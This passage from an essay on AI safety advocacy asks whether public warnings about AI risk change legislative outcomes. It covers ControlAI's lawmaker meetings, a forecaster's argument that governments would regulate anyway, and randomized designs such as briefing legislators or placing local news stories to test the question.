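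Even a successful campaign about jobs or children might not produce rules on loss of control. Legislators who hear from worried parents will probably write a law about chatbots and teenagers. Such a law could be worth having, and it might create expertise that helps later, but a campaigner who chose the theme only for its popularity could end up drawing attention to a problem other than the one they care about.

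The test also provides little evidence about what to tell lawmakers. Between a third and a half of the lawmakers ControlAI met signed a statement about extinction, even though that was the weakest theme with the public. Lawmakers who agreed to a meeting heard a long explanation and could ask questions, while survey respondents saw a sentence or two.

### Whether governments would act anyway

Limiting warnings would matter little if governments respond to AI without them. A writer on AI forecasting argued in late 2023 that they would, and he criticized what he called the assumption of an "inattentive humanity". He pointed to President Biden's executive order, the British summit, congressional hearings and wide press coverage, even though AI had done little harm. Based on the timing, he thought impressive language models had probably prompted this attention, rather than advocates. He gave a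 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models by 2035. Because he expected regulation anyway, he thought advocates should put less effort into general alarm and more into making the rules good.

Some later evidence supports him. Congress had begun paying more attention to AI well before ChatGPT. The 2026 attacks by AI systems on real companies would have worried legislators regardless of what advocates had said.

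But his evidence included the extinction statement and the open letter calling for a pause. Advocacy groups had organised both, so this evidence can hardly show what happens without advocates. The executive order did not last, and Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety by December 2026. California might have paid attention to AI without the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, but it probably would not have had the text of that bill.

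People who favour early alerts answer that unprepared officials will waste a crisis, and the quick agreements after Chernobyl support this view. The two views are compatible. If events will put AI on the agenda anyway, drafting a good bill is more useful than raising more alarm.

Legislatures can prepare in private, since a committee's staff can learn about AI without a press conference. Publicity is more useful later, when a bill has opponents and its sponsors need votes, because a private briefing gives a senator no reason to fear the voters. Publicity can also attract donors and experts to help with the private preparation.

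### What a fair test would need

To test whether limiting public warnings changes the outcome, researchers would have to compare similar legislatures that differ only in whether and how they were warned about AI risk. They would randomly assign each legislature to receive a private briefing, a public warning, both, or neither. The same people would have to present the same facts and ask for the same measure, so that a better argument or a more famous speaker could not explain the result.

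Parts of this question could be tested. In the Niskanen Center podcast interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on sixteen real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them at random. For each bill, he could then compare the positions of legislators he had briefed with those of legislators he hadn't. Someone could do the same with a bill on AI safety.

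Researchers can also assign public warnings at random, though this is harder. For a 2017 study, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen policy subjects in weeks the researchers picked at random. Public discussion of those subjects clearly increased. Researchers could place stories about AI risk in local papers in some states and brief legislators privately in others.

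A trial would need to assign whole states to be briefed or not, because legislators talk to one another. ControlAI's supporters recruited colleagues, so in a trial within one parliament, legislators who got no briefing would soon hear about it from those who did. National news would still reach every state, so the trial could measure the effect of an additional warning but not the effect of having no warnings at all.

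Fifty states is also a small sample. Suppose 25 of them get only private briefings and five pass a law, while the other 25 also get public warnings and ten pass one. Even if publicity had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Researchers would learn more by also recording smaller steps, such as whether a member drafts a bill, a committee amends it, or its text reappears the next year. They would also need to keep watching for several years, since a warning may take that long to have an effect.
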